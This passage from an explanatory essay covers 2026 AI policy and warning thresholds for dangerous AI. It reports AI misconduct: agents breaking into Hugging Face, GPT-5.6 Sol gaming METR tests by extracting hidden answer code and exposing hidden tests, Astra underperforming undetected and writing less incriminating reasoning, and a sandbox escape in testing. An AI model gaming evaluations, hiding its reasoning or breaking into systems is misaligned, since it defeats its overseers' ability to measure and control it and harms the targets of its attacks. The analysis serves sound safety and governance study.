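Five days later, Trump chose Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the president's preferred term for AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, until about the start of February 2027. It is considering whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches, and Clayton has said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The report must also cover the dangers of too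 much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorized the plan.

Trump refused to slow AI down, telling reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said those who wanted to do so were trying to stop the country while it was leading China by a lot. In November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

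The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first exchange would take place by November. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also announce a communication channel for incidents. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station, for example, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the break-in.

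The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the channel's value would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Soares had called for talks with China in July, so here a government did what people who saw the break-in as a warning shot had asked for. But Xi had warned about AI escaping human control the week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-in was probably not the only reason for the agreement. The channel would help the two governments manage an incident but would not make one less likely.

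Two American inquiries could have more force, because their investigators can demand documents. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading laboratories. Axios reported that the commission's investigation had started before OpenAI's disclosure. If so, the July break-in cannot have prompted it.

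The temporary June restriction on Anthropic is the only American measure described here that clearly forced a company to limit its models.

### Congress, voters and the position in December

Congress produced many proposals after July. In September, several senators were negotiating a bill whose main motive, according to people familiar with the talks, was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). If those people were right, his resignation influenced the senators more than the attack did. Grace would find this easy to explain, since someone who gives up a job over a danger risks much more than a company that reports an accident.

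On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation.

In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". A single poll cannot show how much the break-ins changed people's minds. Pew's long-running question would be a better guide, but Pew ran its 2026 survey in June, before OpenAI's disclosure.

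Voters then elected Democratic majorities in both houses. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity prices and land use. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so some of the 56% may have had these concerns in mind without knowing about the break-ins.

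By early December, lawmakers were discussing safety standards, continuous independent testing, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch, but they had not agreed on which to pass, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). They also disagreed about whether a federal law should replace state rules. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The framework the White House sent Congress in March covered other matters, such as children, electricity costs and copyright.

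*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so a bill's supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

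The lack of a federal law by the start of December 2026 is weak evidence that harm cannot lead to one, because only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The European Union took more than two and a half years to agree on its AI Act. At that pace, a law that Congress started work on in July 2026 would pass in early 2029, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face would be several generations old.

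## Warning thresholds set in advance

A legislature that starts work after an incident will probably finish too late, so it would help to decide on the response in advance, as Grace suggested in her reply to Yudkowsky. Researchers and companies have tried versions of this idea, and three of the resulting rules came under pressure in 2026.

### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI and was sceptical of claims that AI threatened humanity, proposed a list of signs in *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because bad air would kill a canary before it killed a person. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four:

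- AI that formulates its own learning problems, a job that people then had to do for it
- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas

According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, driving is a good canary, or early warning sign, because many people are working on it and it requires life-critical decisions in real time. Etzioni left out the full Turing test because he thought the warning would come too late by the time a machine passed it.

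Etzioni meant the list to be reassuring. He thought that after a canary died there would still be ample time to design off-switches for AI and agree on what it must never do. One canary arguably died within months, since Ethan Mollick credits GPT-3, released in 2020, with passing the Winograd schemas. Nobody built an off-switch in response, because nobody was made responsible for doing so in Etzioni's list.

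People could also deny that the canary was a good one. A reader commenting on *Response to Oren Etzioni's How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* would have been much less impressed by human-level scores on the schemas than by a program that passed a Turing test with an expert interrogator. The schemas' rigid format makes them vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. With self-driving cars, people could instead dispute whether the threshold has been met. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but whether they count as "fully" self-driving depends on whether a car must handle every road and all weather.

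### Cremer and Whittlestone's method

Etzioni chose his canaries himself. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, which first appeared in 2021, propose a procedure for choosing them:

1. Name the development that people want to be ready for.
2. Ask a varied group of experts which milestones would make it more likely.
3. Have the experts draw a causal graph together. Each milestone is a point on the graph, and an arrow from one to another means that progress on the first helps to bring about the second.
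4. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, because progress on them would speed up a lot of other things. These are the canaries.
5. Monitor the canaries, and use the warning time to let experts and the public decide how to respond.

They illustrate the method with two developments, harm from language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

Suppose a hospital regulator wants a warning of AI agents that could break into hospital networks unaided. The experts name four milestones: finding unknown flaws in software, keeping up a false identity by email, combining several small attacks into a large one, and keeping track of a task for several days. They agree that the last would help with each of the other three, so the graph has an arrow from it to each of them, and it becomes the canary. Without the graph, the regulator might have watched for false identities, which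 sound more alarming but wouldn't help with any of the other milestones.

The graph's accuracy depends on the experts' beliefs about which capabilities depend on which others. Before 2020, an expert could reasonably have drawn an arrow from lasting memory to passing as a human for fifteen minutes, but GPT-5 passed without lasting memory. A dangerous system could also arrive by a route that isn't on the graph. And the graph has no dates, so a canary can signal that something is coming but not how soon.

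### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if its models reach a stated capability threshold, it will take a stated measure, such as strengthening security or halting training. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that nobody had named a sign and listed what should wait until it appeared. A good if-then commitment comes close to doing both. It also makes asking for a halt less embarrassing for an employee, because the employee is applying a company rule.

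OpenAI made commitments of this kind in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and revised them in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The revised version covers the risk of "severe harm" from biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the first of two thresholds, High, if it makes existing routes to such harm significantly easier. It reaches the second, Critical, if it opens up a new kind of route.

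For hacking, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

### The first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold. It began rolling out the model two days later.

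| What OpenAI had promised | What it did |
|---|---|
| To start work on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding | Tightened security and monitoring from 7 August |
| To halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls and held its largest training run until 28 August, but continued smaller work |
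| To update the framework before any model became Critical | Was still revising it on 18 August |
| To have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development and before release | Announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards did so |

There was substantial evidence that Astra had reached the threshold. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

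Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is harder to decide. It announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough, so the formal finding never led to a halt. A strict reader could say that Astra had the same abilities in August, so all development should have stopped until OpenAI had set its Critical standard. OpenAI can answer that the stricter controls of 7 August were the start of that standard and that it paused whatever did not meet them. The wording of the promise allows both readings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

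Outsiders therefore had to judge the safeguards from OpenAI's own results. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model itself, though released versions have further protections. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

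The threshold changed what OpenAI did. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the finding of 7 August led the company to monitor every use of Astra with tools. The two-week training pause is less clearly due to the threshold, because OpenAI began it after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, but nobody can know what the company would have done about Astra if its agents had attacked no one that summer.

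### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a simpler promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy set capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic would pause if its models reached a level before the required protections were in place.

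Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflect the change, with recommendations for the whole industry first, then Anthropic's own safety roadmap and risk reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

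Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted, since other companies had even less reason to keep a promise that Anthropic could not. Anthropic's defenders can say that openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly ignoring it. But Anthropic withdrew this one before it had required a long pause, and competition was the most predictable reason for wanting to escape it. A company that pauses alone loses most when its rivals are close behind, which is also when everybody is in the greatest hurry.

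The policy has changed often since. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April and May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. That makes five versions in less than five months, after four in the previous 29 months. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes quickly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know in advance which sign will trigger which action.

Anthropic later slowed down without the pledge. Besides the pauses in August, it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). A company can therefore pause without having promised to, but a promise should make the pause predictable, so that a rival or a government can plan around it.

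### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when AGI arrived. Microsoft had received those rights in return for investing billions of dollars. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original clause as a vague trigger that OpenAI could activate alone.

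This gave both companies a financial interest in the definition, since OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, but it could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. Willison, who has traced the clause through successive documents, quotes a further term under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

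The panel's job would have been difficult because researchers disagreed about how to define AGI and whether it had already arrived. On 27 February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition and procedure had not changed.

Two months later they had a new agreement, and the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April do not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Fixed dates have replaced the milestone. OpenAI said the amendment provided certainty. A contract is less certain when hundreds of millions of dollars could depend on whether a panel thinks a machine is as capable as a person.

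The clause divided money and rights between the two companies and was never a safety measure. But it was the best-funded attempt so far to attach consequences to the arrival of AGI, and the companies chose fixed dates instead.

### When the measuring instrument fails

A threshold also needs a measurement that people trust. One of the best-known measures of AI agents is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A task's length is the time a person would need, so a horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model works for ten hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

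The measure produced a usable estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. METR put its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates (METR, 2026).

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
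| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It extracted hidden code that described the expected answer in one task, and used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests in another. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

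Suppose a government had ordered companies to stop training any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. Sol's training could have continued under METR's usual rule but would have had to stop under either of the other two.

How to score cheating depends on the danger being tested for. Someone who wants to know whether Sol can do an engineer's job should count cheating as failure, because an employer wants working software. Someone worried about hacking has reason to score it differently, because finding and exploiting a hole in a test is a minor form of hacking. Even then, it would be wrong to count each such attempt as a success, because stealing an answer does not show that the model could have done the work.

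METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This judgment was sensible, but an alarm matters most when there is a sudden jump, which is what a trend is least useful for detecting.

A lack of warning signs can also be misleading. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because worse behaviour would probably have come to light as well. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol did, but that its written reasoning was also less likely to include incriminating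 information. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being detected.

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed basing shared industry thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is harder to cheat on than a coding task. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

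### One sign or several

In its framework, OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of a test's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous models that the test catches. Improving one usually worsens the other, and combining several signs doesn't remove the tradeoff.

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. A sign appears for 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, for 10% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is dangerous when the sign appears is:

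(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

So the alarm is wrong slightly more often than it is right, even though the sign is quite a good one. Safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones, and even a low rate of false alarms among them adds up. If only 1% of models were dangerous, about 7% of alarms would be correct.

A second, equally reliable sign can reduce false alarms if the rule requires both signs, or catch more dangerous models if it requires only one. If the signs are independent, both will appear for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe ones. At least one will appear for 96% of dangerous models and 19% of safe ones. The table applies each rule to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

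| Rule for acting | Dangerous models caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 | Chance of danger when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both of two signs | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Either of two signs | 96 | 171 | 36% |
| At least two of three signs | 90 | 25 | 78% |

Waiting for both signs makes the alarm far more believable but misses 36 dangerous models instead of 20. Acting on either sign misses only four but raises 171 false alarms. The last rule, which uses three tests, misses fewer dangerous models and raises fewer false alarms than a single sign, which is a good argument for having all three.

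But real signs are not independent, because the tests often share a weakness and go wrong together. If a company trains a model on material that resembles hacking tests, its scores on all of them will rise at once. If a model recognises tests and underperforms on purpose, all of them may fail to trigger a warning. Two apparently separate results can also come from the same laboratory, software or team.

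Suppose that when the first sign gives a false alarm, the second does too half the time instead of 10% of the time, and that when the first correctly detects danger, the second does too 90% of the time. Each sign alone is as accurate as before, but when both appear, the probability of danger is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.045), or about 62%, instead of 88%. If the second sign always copied the first, it would add no information, and the probability would be 47%, the same as with one sign.

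People who design an alarm should therefore look for tests that would fail for different reasons. OpenAI did some of this with Astra, using a public test, a private test built from newer flaws, and trials led by experts, so memorised answers could not explain all three results. However, all three results came from OpenAI, which also had to decide what they meant.

### Who decides, and what a false alarm costs

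Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before each stage of a model's development. So the people who decide whether a model has crossed a warning threshold work for the company that would lose money by stopping.

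Outside testers have limited power to correct them. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR understood this review as a check for secrets and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. In May, OpenAI published a document relating its practices to new rules in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the company's own framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

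A company can also lower its standards if a rival does. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce safeguards when another developer releases a Critical or High model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself judges whether the most important one, the limit on added risk, is met.

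Cremer and Whittlestone want the people affected by AI to have a say in how it is governed. Public participation would be too slow for an urgent decision about whether to shut down a training run, but it could settle in advance how many false alarms to tolerate. The answer depends on how people weigh a delayed medicine or a lost contract against a small chance of disaster, which is not a technical question.

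The disruption a false alarm causes depends on the response. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it is practical because each pause affects one activity. OpenAI also admits that the safeguards in the released version of Astra will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

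A company can therefore respond to weak signs with cheap precautions and to strong signs with expensive ones. With the numbers above, it might add monitoring when either sign appeared and halt training only when both did. Even expensive precautions can be worthwhile against a danger as large as the one in OpenAI's framework. A 1% chance of losing $200 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, so a pause that reliably removed that chance would be worthwhile if it cost less than $2 billion.

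A company, however, bears all the harm of a false alarm, while most of the harm from a missed one falls on other people. So it will tend to prefer the rule that waits for both signs, even if the public would be safer with a rule that acts on either. False alarms also do harm later, because staff who have repeatedly stopped work for nothing will start to ignore the alarm, as Grace's travellers did at the airport.

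Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind competitors that don't. They want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed limit. According to InfoCom, their proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
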